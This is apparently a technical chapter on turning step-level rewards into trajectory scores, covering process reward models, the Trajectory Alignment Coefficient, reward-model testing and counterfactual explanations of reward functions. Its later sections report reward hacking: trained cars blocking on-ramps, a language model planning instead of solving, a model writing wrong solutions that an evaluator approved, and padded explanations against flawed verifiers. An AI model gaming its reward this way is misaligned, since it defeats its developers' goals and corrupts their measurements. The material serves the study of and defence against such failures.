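A sum gives every step equal influence on the total. That makes little sense for a proof, where one false step can ruin the argument. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore assume in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that a solution is correct if and only if all its steps are correct. They only have labels for whether the final answer was right.

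Their instances are prefixes, each consisting of the problem and the solution up to some step. They use prefixes because it is unclear what it means for a step to be correct when it builds on an earlier mistake. A prefix has the label 1 if it contains an error and 0 otherwise. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too, so the label of the whole solution is the maximum of its prefix labels. This is the standard assumption of multiple instance learning.

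The researchers first tried the obvious pooling function, the maximum. Performance improved for a while and then collapsed. On incorrect solutions, the trained model gave error probabilities near zero to all the early prefixes and a high probability only to the last. The last prefix is the complete solution, so a model that judges it correctly and outputs zero for every other prefix always gets the maximum right. Training with a maximum therefore doesn't penalise this shortcut.

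Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with a softmax-weighted sum. If p₁, …, p_T are the predicted error probabilities of the prefixes, the prediction for the solution is

Σ w_t p_t, with w_t = e^(p_t/α) / Σ e^(p_j/α).

Prefixes with a higher predicted error get more weight, and the temperature α controls how much more. As α approaches 0, the combined prediction approaches the maximum of the prefix predictions, and as α grows, it approaches their mean. Suppose a solution has three steps and the second is wrong. The table shows the combined prediction, which should be 1, for three possible sets of prefix predictions.

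| Predictions for the three prefixes | Maximum | Weighted sum, α = 1 | Weighted sum, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.845 | 0.997 |
| 0, 0, 1 (only the last prefix) | 1 | 0.576 | 0.987 |
| 1, 1, 1 (every prefix) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum is the same for each of these rows. The weighted sum ranks the correct predictions above the shortcut, but it ranks blaming every prefix above both. Correct solutions are needed to counter this. If a similar first step also appears in solutions with the right answer, calling it an error there is penalised.

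The researchers' consistency theorem depends on this pressure. It assumes that, for some number M, any set of error-free prefixes appears in incorrect solutions at most M times as often as in correct ones. For a single error-free prefix, this means at least one in 1 + M of the solutions that contain it are correct. Under this assumption and with a small enough α, the true prefix labels are the only predictions that minimise the expected cross-entropy loss, apart from prefixes that almost never occur. A second theorem states that if a sequence of models approaches this minimum loss, their predictions converge in probability to the true labels.

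The table shows why α must be small. With α = 1, giving the harmless first prefix a high error score reduces the loss on this solution by 0.169. If such prefixes appear mostly in failed solutions, that reduction can outweigh the increase in loss elsewhere. With α = 0.2, the reduction is only 0.003. But a very small α brings back the problem of the maximum, because nearly all the training signal goes to one prefix. The theorems also describe the best possible model, which training may not find. Jia and colleagues kept the weights fixed while calculating each update, because otherwise a prefix that already had a high error score would have it pushed ever higher. In one experiment, this raised the average score for finding errors from 62.5 to 64.3.

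They measured this on ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 maths solutions in which experts have marked the first error, if there is one. Methods are scored by F1, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on flawless ones. In the main experiments, the researchers trained on final answers only. With a three-billion-parameter language model, their method averaged 37.6, against 30.9 for the best rival. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it averaged 40.2, against 38.1. The gain for the larger model is small, and the researchers had chosen α = 1 using one of the benchmark's four parts. On the hardest part, the larger model found the first error in only 11.3% of flawed solutions.

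The method scored much higher in an experiment with cleaner labels. The researchers used solutions in which people had marked the first error, but kept only whether each solution contained an error. With a different language model and α = 0.2, the method scored 64.3, close to the score of a model trained on the position of every error. A right answer is a weaker label, since a solution can reach it through faulty reasoning. But when the researchers replaced 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones and still labelled them correct, the score fell only to 62.0. False labels of this kind therefore explain at most part of the gap between the two experiments, which also used different language models and training data.

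### Attention, segments and partial texts

In an attention-weighted model, a separate part of the network learns how much each step should count. If z_t is the network's internal representation of step t and ω is a learned function, the weights and the overall score are

a_t = e^(ω(z_t)) / Σ e^(ω(z_j)), score = ψ(Σ a_t z_t),

where ψ is the final scoring layer. For the kitchen robot's trajectory B, the network could learn to put nearly all the weight on the dangerous first step.

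For a maths solution, though, attention could just as well put all the weight on the last prefix, because nothing ties the weights to where the errors are. Jia and colleagues found that their rule was better at finding errors than two attention-based rules, one of which scores every prefix before weighting it. Attention weights also add up to 1, so, much like a mean, they don't account for repetition. If each z_t depends only on the current state, trajectory C, which is A twice over, gets the same score as A.

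A designer must also decide how long a step is, because a single token can be a word fragment such as "cod", whose meaning is unclear until the next token. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides text where the language model is unsure what comes next. It measures this uncertainty with entropy, which is 0 when one token is certain and about 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely. A token whose entropy exceeds a chosen threshold starts a new segment. The reward model scores each segment, and training uses the Bradley–Terry formula to compare the average segment scores of two answers with a person's preference between them.

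When Yin and colleagues then train a language model, they add up the segment rewards instead of averaging them. As the maze example showed, comparisons of averages cannot determine the constant in each step's reward, so the researchers set it by normalising the rewards. For each relative position in an answer, they estimate the mean and spread of segment rewards, subtract the mean and divide by the spread. An average segment then earns about 0, so adding one barely changes the total. This convention is reasonable, but it does not come from people's preferences. Finally, the researchers divide each segment's reward equally among its tokens, which gives the language model more frequent feedback without changing the total.

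In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) keeps a single score for the whole text but also trains the scores of partial texts to predict it. A standard reward model produces an output at every token, but training uses only the last. Nikulkov adds two penalties to the usual loss, one for the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and one for the squared difference between each score and the next. Both treat the later score as a fixed target, so training moves the earlier score towards it. If half the texts with a certain opening end with a score of 2 and half with 0, the best score for the opening is 1, the expected final score.

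A step's contribution is then the change in score it causes. If the scores after successive steps are 1, 1.5 and 0.5, starting from 0, the contributions are 1, 0.5 and −1. However many steps there are, the contributions add up to the final score, here 0.5, so summing them adds no length bias of its own. In one example, a language model listed the Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at the mistake and partly recovered over the next numbers, which were correct.

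The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, predicted the preferred answer from the first half of each answer with 88.9% accuracy, up from 60.1%. Accuracy on complete answers barely changed, at 93.6%. On ProcessBench, a version with eight billion parameters scored 44.9, against 43.2 for the best rival trained only on final answers. A much larger model trained on step labels scored 78.3. Part of this gap may arise because an expected final score measures how well the answer is likely to turn out, which depends on who continues the text. A correct step can therefore score low if the writer usually fails from there, and a wrong step can score high if the writer usually notices the mistake.

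### When labels on whole trajectories are enough

Outcome supervision uses one label per trajectory, and process supervision uses one label per step. Step labels take a lot of work to collect because someone has to read and judge every step. Outcome labels long seemed to require far more data, because there are so many possible trajectories. With two choices at each of 20 steps, there are about a million trajectories but only 40 combinations of step and choice.

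Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning a good policy from outcome labels needs more data than learning it from step labels by at most a factor polynomial in the length of the trajectory. The proof relies on standard assumptions about how well the data cover the relevant states and actions, but the data need not cover every whole trajectory.

A small case shows how this is possible. Suppose that several runs pass through the same state halfway, with two different first halves and two different second halves. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in a model's total scores for the first halves, and f₁ and f₂ those for the second halves. If the model has learned the correct totals for three of the four combinations, then

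e₁ + f₁ = 0, e₁ + f₂ = 0 and e₂ + f₁ = 0.

So e₂ + f₂ = 0, and the model also scores the fourth combination correctly without having been trained on it. The scores of the halves may still be wrong, since an error in one can cancel an error in the other. Such errors don't affect the choice between these runs, but they can mislead a designer who wants to know which step went wrong.

The argument works only if runs share states. For a language model, the state is usually the entire text so far, which two long solutions rarely share. Covering the final states then means covering whole solutions, which is difficult with either kind of label. The total must also be a sum. Ren and Xie's exponential lower bound applies to a label that records only whether every step succeeded, which is the weakest-link rule. With 20 steps, two choices per step and data from random choices, a correct first step leads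 to success only once in about 524,000 runs, so M in Jia, Fang and colleagues' assumption is also about 524,000. Their method is more likely to work on maths problems that language models already solve fairly often, because correct openings then regularly appear in correct solutions.

If a designer can restart a task from any intermediate point, outcome labels can also supply step rewards directly. The designer lets some policy finish the task many times from each point and records how often it succeeds. A step's advantage is the success rate after the step minus the policy's average success rate from the state before it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. For example, if the estimated chance of success is 0.5 at the start of a written solution and 0.6, 0.2 and 0 after its three steps, the step rewards are 0.1, −0.4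 and −0.2. These sum to the outcome, 0, minus the initial 0.5. Every solution to the same problem has the same 0.5 subtracted, so the ranking does not change. Adding up the success rates themselves would reward stalling, because a solution could earn 0.6 for every step it spent at a promising point.

The benefit of step labels depends on the task. Jia, Fang and colleagues tested error-finding outside mathematics on a dataset covering 14 fields, from law to physics. Using the same language model, they scored 46.0 with whole-solution labels and 49.5 with step labels. Step labels can make little or no difference when the task is to choose among finished solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues trained one process reward model on human step labels and another without any labels, then used each to pick the best of eight solutions. The first picked a correct answer 60.0% of the time and the second 60.1%.

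## Testing a trajectory-level model before relying on it

To check whether a model scores trajectories well, a designer compares its scores with a reference on trajectories outside the training data. The reference can be the true return, if a simulator supplies it, or a person's choices. The result depends heavily on the measure of agreement and on which trajectories the designer tests.

### Three measures of agreement

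Pearson correlation measures how close the model's scores y come to a rising straight-line function of the true scores x. With x̄ and ȳ as the means, it is

correlation = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ (x − x̄)² · Σ (y − ȳ)²)

and ranges from −1 to 1. Doubling every trajectory's score or adding 10 to each of them does not change it.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of trajectory pairs in which the model scores the better one higher. It needs only comparisons, so it also works when the reference is a person who cannot rate quality numerically.

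The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) comes from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. It applies a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, to the order in which a reward function and a person (or two reward functions) place the same trajectories:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y those that only the person ties. TAC is 1 when the two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, TAC is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 75% gives a TAC of 0.5.

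Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car whose reward function assigns 10 to a safe drive, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A style of driving that ends safely 90% of the time and in a crash 10% of the time has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two orderings of these four options agree on five of the six possible pairs, which gives a TAC of (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. That score seems fairly high, even though the reward function prefers a 10% chance of a crash to staying parked.

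None of the three measures is enough on its own. Suppose nine runs of the kitchen robot have true scores of 1 to 9, and a tenth has a true score of −1,000 because the robot injured someone. One model scores the injury run correctly but reverses the order of the other nine. Another scores the nine harmless runs correctly but gives the injury run 1.5, which ranks it above the worst harmless run.

| Model | Pearson correlation | Pairwise accuracy | TAC |
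|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the injury, reverses the rest | 1.00 | 20% | −0.60 |
| Misses the injury, orders the rest correctly | 0.40 | 98% | 0.96 |

Pearson correlation is almost perfect for the model that detects the injury, because one extreme value outweighs all the others. The model that misses the injury still scores almost perfectly on the other two measures, because ranking the injury above a harmless run is only one mistake in 45 pairs.

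Even a well-fitted model may score poorly, either because the summary limits how well any model can predict or because the people who supply the reference judgments disagree. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked ten people who knew the racing game to compare pairs of computer-driven races. These people agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. If everyone picks the majority's answer with the same probability on every pair, that probability must be about 88%, and no model could match individual answers more often than that.

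### What the coefficient has done in practice

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether TAC helps people choose between reward functions, using 11 participants with experience of reinforcement learning. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent must find food and water and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants saw 12 trajectories in order of quality, supposedly ranked by an expert, and then made four choices between two reward functions in each of three conditions. The better reward function was the one that trained agents to spend more time without hunger.

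| Information given | Better reward function chosen | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, TAC and a plot of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

With the reward functions alone, 55% of participants did no better than chance. They also took about twice as long as with TAC, but this difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also excludes the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

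Choosing between reward functions was easier in the study than in real reward design. The ranking came from the task's own success measure, so it contained no human error. In 11 of the 12 pairs, one reward function trained agents to average about 30 to 52 steps without hunger, and the other fewer than two. The results therefore show that TAC helps people reject a bad reward function, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps with close decisions.

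In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a lunar lander's reward. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioner had seen TAC and 20% otherwise. With five or six people per group, the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The researchers also turned TAC into a training loss by replacing the count of correct pairs with a smooth function of the difference in returns. A designer who trains a model this way needs fresh comparisons to test it, since a high TAC on the training pairs only shows that the optimisation worked.

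Two studies suggest how much data a test needs. In Hungry-Thirsty, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues computed TAC for 54 reward functions, using small sets of trajectories and a set of 1,200. The values from the small sets correlated with those from the large set at 0.80 with 10 trajectories, 0.83 with 12, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. Ma and colleagues asked the harder question of whether TAC predicts which of two reward functions will train the preferred racing agent. Its predictions were comfortably better than guessing only after about 100 comparisons. Their own system collected at most 40 per run, so they doubt that filtering reward functions by TAC helped it much. The two findings are closer than they look, because each comparison covers one pair of trajectories and a ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs.

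TAC values also vary widely between tasks. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports TAC for five ways of learning a reward on three simulated walking, running and standing tasks. One method scored 0.88 on running but 0.35 on standing, while another scored 0.60 and 0.63. No single value indicates a good model on every task, so a designer should compare a model's TAC with that of simpler models on the same trajectories.

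### How length distorts the measures

Suppose three trajectories have true returns of 4, 3 and 2, and a model's only error is adding 1 to the reward at every step.

| Length | True return | Model's return | True average | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The model ranks trajectories in the reverse order of their true returns, with a pairwise accuracy of 0%, a TAC of −1 and a Pearson correlation of −0.96. All three measures are perfect when the model is tested on averages instead.

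This does not contradict Muslimani and colleagues' theorem that adding a constant to the reward leaves TAC unchanged, because the theorem applies to trajectories that never end. Adding β to each step of those trajectories adds the same amount, β/(1 − γ), to every return, where γ is the discount factor. A trajectory that ends after T steps gains β(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which depends on T.

Their other theorem, on potential-based shaping, has a similar limit. This common way to give an agent earlier feedback adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. In an endless trajectory, all these terms cancel except the one for the first state, so TAC does not change as long as the trajectories start alike. In a trajectory that ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) for the last state also remains, and it can change how trajectories rank unless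 the designer sets Φ to 0 in every final state.

Ma and colleagues computed TAC on average rewards because their clips varied in length and a race resembles a task without an end. That is reasonable for ranking clips, but adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change a ranking by averages, and it can change what a trained agent does. A designer can compute TAC on both averages and returns. If it is high on averages and low on returns, the constant is probably the cause.

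A poor model can also appear accurate when the test runs vary widely in length. Suppose again that coin tosses decide at each step whether the kitchen robot is fast and whether a person is near, so each step earns −0.75 on average. If runs last from 10 to 500 steps, a model that scores each run as minus its length has a correlation of 0.96 with the true return, even though it ignores what the robot did. Among runs of 200 to 220 steps, its correlation is 0.16.

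### A test procedure

The test should begin by splitting whole trajectories into training and test sets. A hundred trajectories form 4,950 pairs, and if the pairs are divided at random, nearly every trajectory ends up in both sets. A flexible model can then do well by memorising which trajectories people liked. Clips from the same run should stay on the same side of the split, as should runs from the same starting situation, such as the same kitchen with the same pile of dishes. *SeekJudge* (2026), which describes a judge for agents that operate computers, includes two checks of this kind. The researchers divided the trajectories into five groups and scored each group with a version of the model trained on the other four. They also fitted the model on one benchmark and tested it on two others.

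Next, the designer fits a model whose only input is the trajectory's length, using the same comparisons and loss. The full model should clearly outperform it. The designer then sorts the test trajectories into bands of similar length and reports agreement for pairs within each band and for pairs from different bands.

The remaining tests alter the trajectories. To check whether the model is sensitive to a single bad state, the designer can change a slow step near a person to a fast one. This lowers the true return by 4. A model that receives only the sums of speed v and nearness n cannot detect the danger, and its score will rise if it gives speed a positive weight. Replacing a step is better than inserting one because it keeps the length the same. Repeating the test on short and long runs, and with several bad steps at once, is also useful. Zheng used a similar test for step-level scores,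 deleting a necessary step from a maths solution.

To test whether order matters, the designer shuffles the states and asks the judge to compare the shuffled run with the original. A model that sums over states gives both runs the same score, which is a mistake only if the judge prefers one. Full shuffling often produces impossible runs, in which the robot jumps from one side of the kitchen to the other, and a network with memory may score the shuffled run differently only because of the jumps. Swapping two self-contained stretches, such as washing the plates and wiping the table, avoids this problem.

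Finally, the test needs trajectories from a different policy, preferably the one that will later train on the scores. Razin and colleagues found that some reward models were accurate on text from other language models but not on text from the model in training. Training with these reward models worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises while real quality falls.

| Test | What failure looks like | Choice to reconsider |
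|---|---|---|
| New trajectories and starting situations | Agreement is much lower than on the training data | Number of features and weights, or variety of the training runs |
| Length-only model | It does nearly as well as the full model | Sum or mean, and whether longer runs in the data were usually better or worse |
| Length bands | Agreement is high overall but low within bands | The features, which add little beyond length |
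| Length bands | Agreement is low only for long runs | A mean that dilutes rare events, or a nonlinear model given unusually large totals |
| One bad state | The score stays the same or rises | A missing feature or product of features |
| One bad state | The score falls less in longer runs | The mean |
| Several bad states | The second one has no effect | The maximum, the minimum or a failure flag |
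| Changed order | The judge has a preference but the scores are equal | A summary that ignores order |
| Different policy | Agreement drops | Training runs that resemble one another too closely |

### Why a model can pass and still be unsafe to optimise

All these tests use existing trajectories, but an agent trained on the model's scores produces new ones and seeks those that score highest. If the kitchen robot moves fast when alone and slows down near people in every stored run, a model that rewards only speed passes every test on those runs. An agent trained on that model will move fast all the time. If people are near for half of its steps, its average score per step rises from 0.5 to 1, while its average true reward falls from 0.5 to −1.5.

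*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In a traffic simulator where the true goal was short journeys, average speed was a good proxy under ordinary driving. But autonomous cars trained to maximise it blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely and left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

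The same happened in all five environments. In one, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one was treated as the true reward. When a language model was trained on the proxy with no penalty for moving away from the base policy, its score on the larger model fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the penalty, its score rose to 16.94.

A bound proved by Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, shows how far a correlation can be trusted:

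true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

Here r is the correlation under the base policy and g is the gain in average proxy reward. Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The quantity χ² measures how much the agent's behaviour has shifted. Each state-action pair adds (p − b)²/b to it, where b is the pair's share of the base policy's steps and p is its share of the new policy's steps.

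Suppose one kind of step grows from 1% of behaviour to 50%, while everything else shrinks in proportion. Then χ² is about 24.25. With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of 2, the bound is 1.8 − 0.436 × 4.5 ≈ −0.16, so the true reward may have fallen. If the new policy does things that the base policy never did, the bound gives no guarantee, because the true reward for those actions can be arbitrarily bad. The bound describes the worst case, and the true reward may well rise in practice, but a high correlation on stored data cannot rule out a fall.

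Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prefer TAC to training an agent and measuring its performance. Training took a lot of resources in their environments, and they argue that TAC tests how a reward function ranks all trajectories instead of only those it ranks highest. But an optimising agent seeks out the highest-ranked trajectories. Their 500 test trajectories came from agents trained on the true reward, so they do not show what an agent trained on the learned reward would do.

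Ma and colleagues studied reward functions that a language model had written for their racing game. They found that how closely a function correlated with the experts' reward function was almost unrelated to the finishing positions of the agents trained on it (Pearson correlation −0.18). Some of the generated functions trained better agents than the experts' function did, so matching it was an imperfect goal.

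A reward model can be good at choosing between finished answers and still fail when used for training. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a step-level reward model for maths on human labels. They used it to pick one of 1,024 stored answers to each problem in the MATH collection, and it picked a right answer for 62.6% of problems, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single attempt. When they then trained a language model using the sum of the step scores as the reward, training collapsed at the start, and the language model learned to describe how it would approach a problem without solving it.

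In one example, a wrong answer began with three planning steps, which scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The six solution steps that followed scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. The whole answer scored 2.54, but the planning alone would have scored 2.71. Training reinforces each step according to the total score from that step onwards. That total was positive for every planning step and negative for every solution step, so training made planning more likely and solving less likely, even though the first solution step scored 0.90.

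The researchers replaced the sum with the minimum, which stopped the early collapse and matched the results of training on correct final answers in 30% as many steps. However, a model can still score higher by omitting a solution that contains a mistake. In this example, the planning alone has a minimum of 0.75, while the full answer has a minimum of −0.70.

The decline can also come late in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model whose reward came from an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. A test early in training would have missed this problem. Giving the evaluator the true answers to 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

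Training on a learned reward can also go well. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a step-by-step judge's final verdict on each solution as the reward. A language model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, against 43.9% for one trained on correct final answers. They also tried a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps the judge marked correct. Because that share is an average, padding can raise it. Adding 16 trivial correct steps to a four-step solution with one wrong step would lift this part of the reward from 0.30 to 0.38.

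The most direct test is to run the optimisation as a trial and record the true reward alongside the learned one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) does this with a four-billion-parameter language model that explains decisions made under written policies. The researchers trained the model against seven deliberately flawed verifiers, including one that checked only outcomes and one that used an outdated policy. An exact verifier also scored every attempt, so they could compare the flawed scores with the true ones throughout. On real policies, the model padded its explanations, but the overall accuracy score did not show this.

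If there is no exact verifier, a person can inspect the highest-scoring trajectories at intervals during training. These are the trajectories the model is most likely to have overrated, even if it is unbiased on average. If 100 trajectories are equally good and the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring trajectory is overrated by about 2.5 on average. A random sample of the same size would probably miss the most overrated trajectories.

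## A worked case: a model standing in for a person who studies a reward function

A model of trajectories can also stand in for a person trying to understand a reward function. Wehner and colleagues wanted to measure automatically how much someone could learn about a reward function from explanations of it, so they trained a neural network on the explanations and tested what it had learned. This is the network whose correlation with the actual rewards was at most 0.60, a result the paper does not fully explain. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023), the master's thesis behind the paper, reports further results that narrow down the possible reasons.

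### Explaining a reward with pairs of trajectories

When a learned reward function is a neural network, a person can tell almost nothing about what it rewards from its weights. Wehner and colleagues explain such a function with counterfactuals, which compare what happened with what could have happened. In their illustration, a car drives in a straight line and receives a reward of 4, which means little by itself. Next to it they show a car that starts from the same place, swerves towards the other lane and receives 2. A viewer who compares the two can guess that the function penalises swerving.

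Each explanation consists of two partial trajectories and the average reward per step of each. The two trajectories start in the same state and then follow different actions. Altering single states instead could create states that no sequence of actions can produce, and single states don't show plans that take several steps.

The researchers tested the method in a 6 × 6 grid world representing a burning building, with obstacles, seven people to rescue and a fire extinguisher in one corner. The true reward is 10 for each person saved and 1 for each step spent on the extinguisher's cell, and every run lasts 75 steps. An agent trained on this reward produced 1,000 demonstrations, from which the researchers learned a reward function using an adversarial method like those used in imitation learning. They then used the pairs to explain this learned function, which scores one step at a time and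 does not match the true reward exactly.

### Choosing which pairs to show

A run of 75 steps has many possible starting points and far more possible continuations. To choose among them, Wehner and colleagues took six criteria from research on explanations and adapted them to trajectories.

| Criterion | What it favours | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large effect on the reward | Absolute difference between the two average rewards |
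| Proximity | Similar trajectories | Distance from each step to its closest match in the other trajectory |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown | Differences in length, starting time and whether the reward rises or falls |
| State importance | Starting points where the choice of action matters | How strongly the agent's policy prefers some actions to others |
| Realisticness | Behaviour that a trained agent might show | The counterfactual's average reward minus the original's |
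| Sparsity | Short pairs | Total number of steps |

The researchers rescale each measure to lie between 0 and 1 and add them with adjustable weights to get a quality value. Some criteria conflict. For example, longer and less similar trajectories tend to differ more in reward, which improves validity, but they do worse on sparsity and proximity. Validity and realisticness agree only when the counterfactual scores higher than the original, so with high weights on both, the search favours counterfactuals that improve on what the agent did. For state importance, the paper gives the formula for entropy, which is highest where the policy is most uncertain. The text describes the opposite, so a minus sign is presumably missing.

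Two algorithms search for pairs with a high quality value. Deviate and Continue starts from each state of the original run in turn. It takes three steps to states that differ from those in the original, then follows the agent's policy with a 55% chance of stopping at each step. It keeps the best pair it finds.

Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization also tries every starting state but explores more continuations, using a form of the tree search found in game-playing programs. Each branch is an action, and one extra action ends the trajectory. Before choosing an action, the algorithm runs ten trials. In each trial it extends a branch, completes the trajectory with random actions, computes the quality value of the resulting pair and updates its estimate for that branch. The baseline pairs came from random starting points and random actions.

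All three generators take legal actions in the simulator, so every counterfactual is a trajectory that could occur. Counterfactuals written as text don't have this guarantee. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models by rewriting answers to change broad qualities and checking whether the reward model's preference changes. For some comparisons, the method may find no rewrite that reverses the preference.

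### From a partial trajectory to 46 numbers

The network that stands in for a person needs inputs of a fixed size, so Wehner and colleagues summarise each partial trajectory with hand-made features. The table groups these features by aggregation rule.

| Kind of feature | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 19 | Steps with 0, 1, … 7 people still in danger; steps with the nearest person 0, 1, … 10 cells away |
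| Other counts | 17 | Steps on the extinguisher, next to a wall or in each quarter of the grid; missed chances to save someone |
| Mean | 6 | Distance to the nearest person; the agent's coordinates |
| Change from start to end | 1 | People saved |
| End value | 1 | People still in danger at the end |
| Length | 1 | Number of steps |

These add up to 45, although the paper gives the total as 46. The histograms here record numbers of steps rather than shares, so 36 of the 45 features are counts.

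The network has to predict the average reward per step. The researchers chose the average so that length would not bias the learning. Both trajectories in a pair have the same length, so averaging never changes which of them scores higher, but it makes different pairs comparable.

People learn from a counterfactual by comparing it with the original, but they also learn from each example separately. The researchers therefore trained the network on two tasks. Let R be the average reward of a trajectory, M the network's prediction, o the original and c the counterfactual. The losses are

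separate loss = (M(o) − R(o))² + (M(c) − R(c))²

contrastive loss = [(M(o) − M(c)) − (R(o) − R(c))]²

The two cars have rewards of 4 and 2. Predictions of 5 and 3 give a separate loss of 2 and a contrastive loss of 0, because they match the effect of swerving exactly. Predictions of 3 and 3 give the same separate loss but a contrastive loss of 4.

The network has four layers. The two tasks share the early layers, and each has its own final layer. The network takes the features of both trajectories together, so it cannot score one trajectory alone. In the thesis, the contrastive loss has three times the weight of the separate loss in updates to the shared layers, though varying this ratio between 1/8 and 40 had no clear effect on the results.

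Each generator produced 1,000 pairs, one from each of 1,000 runs. The researchers used 800 for training and the other 200 for testing. Some generators might produce pairs that are easier to predict, so the main test combined the 600 test pairs from all three. The score was the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual values.

### Which pairs taught the network most

The two kinds of correlation in the table come from the thesis. The paper reports the same ranking.

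| | Monte Carlo | Deviate and Continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality value | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds to generate a pair | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |
| Average starting step | 21.0 | 20.5 | 42.6 |
| Correlation, separate rewards | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Correlation, difference in reward | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

The network learned the most from pairs generated by the Monte Carlo search, but generating 1,000 of them took about four hours, compared with 40 seconds for random pairs. The researchers also tried 30 sets of weights for the six criteria and used the most informative ones in this comparison. The random generator has no such weights, so tuning may explain part of the Monte Carlo search's advantage.

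In the experiment with 30 sets of weights, putting more weight on validity was most closely associated with better predictions. Sparsity made little difference or hurt. Wehner and colleagues caution that people may still need short explanations, because a person can follow only a few features at once, while a network can process dozens.

The ranking also depended on the learner. When the researchers replaced the network with a linear model, the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and Deviate and Continue did better than the Monte Carlo search. They consider this weak evidence against the Monte Carlo search because the linear model learned little from any of the pairs.

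Besides lost information and too few or too similar training examples, the learned reward function's erratic behaviour may help explain why even the best correlation was so low. It often gave different rewards in situations that looked alike. The thesis adds that pairs of trajectories may be an imperfect way to explain a reward function.

### How much the summary hid

Wehner and colleagues expected the summary to lose a lot of detail about individual states. They accepted the loss because trajectories differ in length and because they wanted the network to judge behaviour over several steps.

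The thesis suggests that less information was lost than the figure of 0.60 implies. Each network also predicted rewards for the 200 unseen pairs from the generator that had produced its training data, and the correlation was at least 0.95 for all three generators. Squaring this shows that the features contained enough information to explain at least 90% of the variance in reward among pairs like those the network was trained on. Lost information, an erratic reward function or a general shortage of examples would have lowered these correlations too, so the drop on the combined test set probably came mainly from poor coverage of situations.

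The starting points fit this explanation. Random pairs began at step 43 on average, when the agent had usually rescued more of the people, while pairs from the other two generators began at about step 21. A network trained on random pairs would have had fewer training examples from the busier early stages. Trajectories from different generators may still have had the same summary but different rewards, which a test on one generator's pairs would not reveal. Training one network on pairs from all three generators would show whether the features are sufficient for the combined set.

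The form of the summary may have made it harder to apply the learned rule to new pairs, even if little information was missing. Nobody has tested this, but most of the features are counts, while the label is an average. For example, if the reward is 1 for each step on the extinguisher and 0 otherwise, three steps there give an average of 1 in a three-step run but 0.5 in a six-step run. The network therefore has to learn to divide the count by the length. If it sees only three-step runs in training, it can instead learn to add one third for each step on the extinguisher. It would then predict an average of 2 instead of 1 for a six-step run spent entirely on the extinguisher. A linear model cannot divide one input by another, which may partly explain its poor results. Dividing the counts by the run's length before giving them to the model would avoid this problem.

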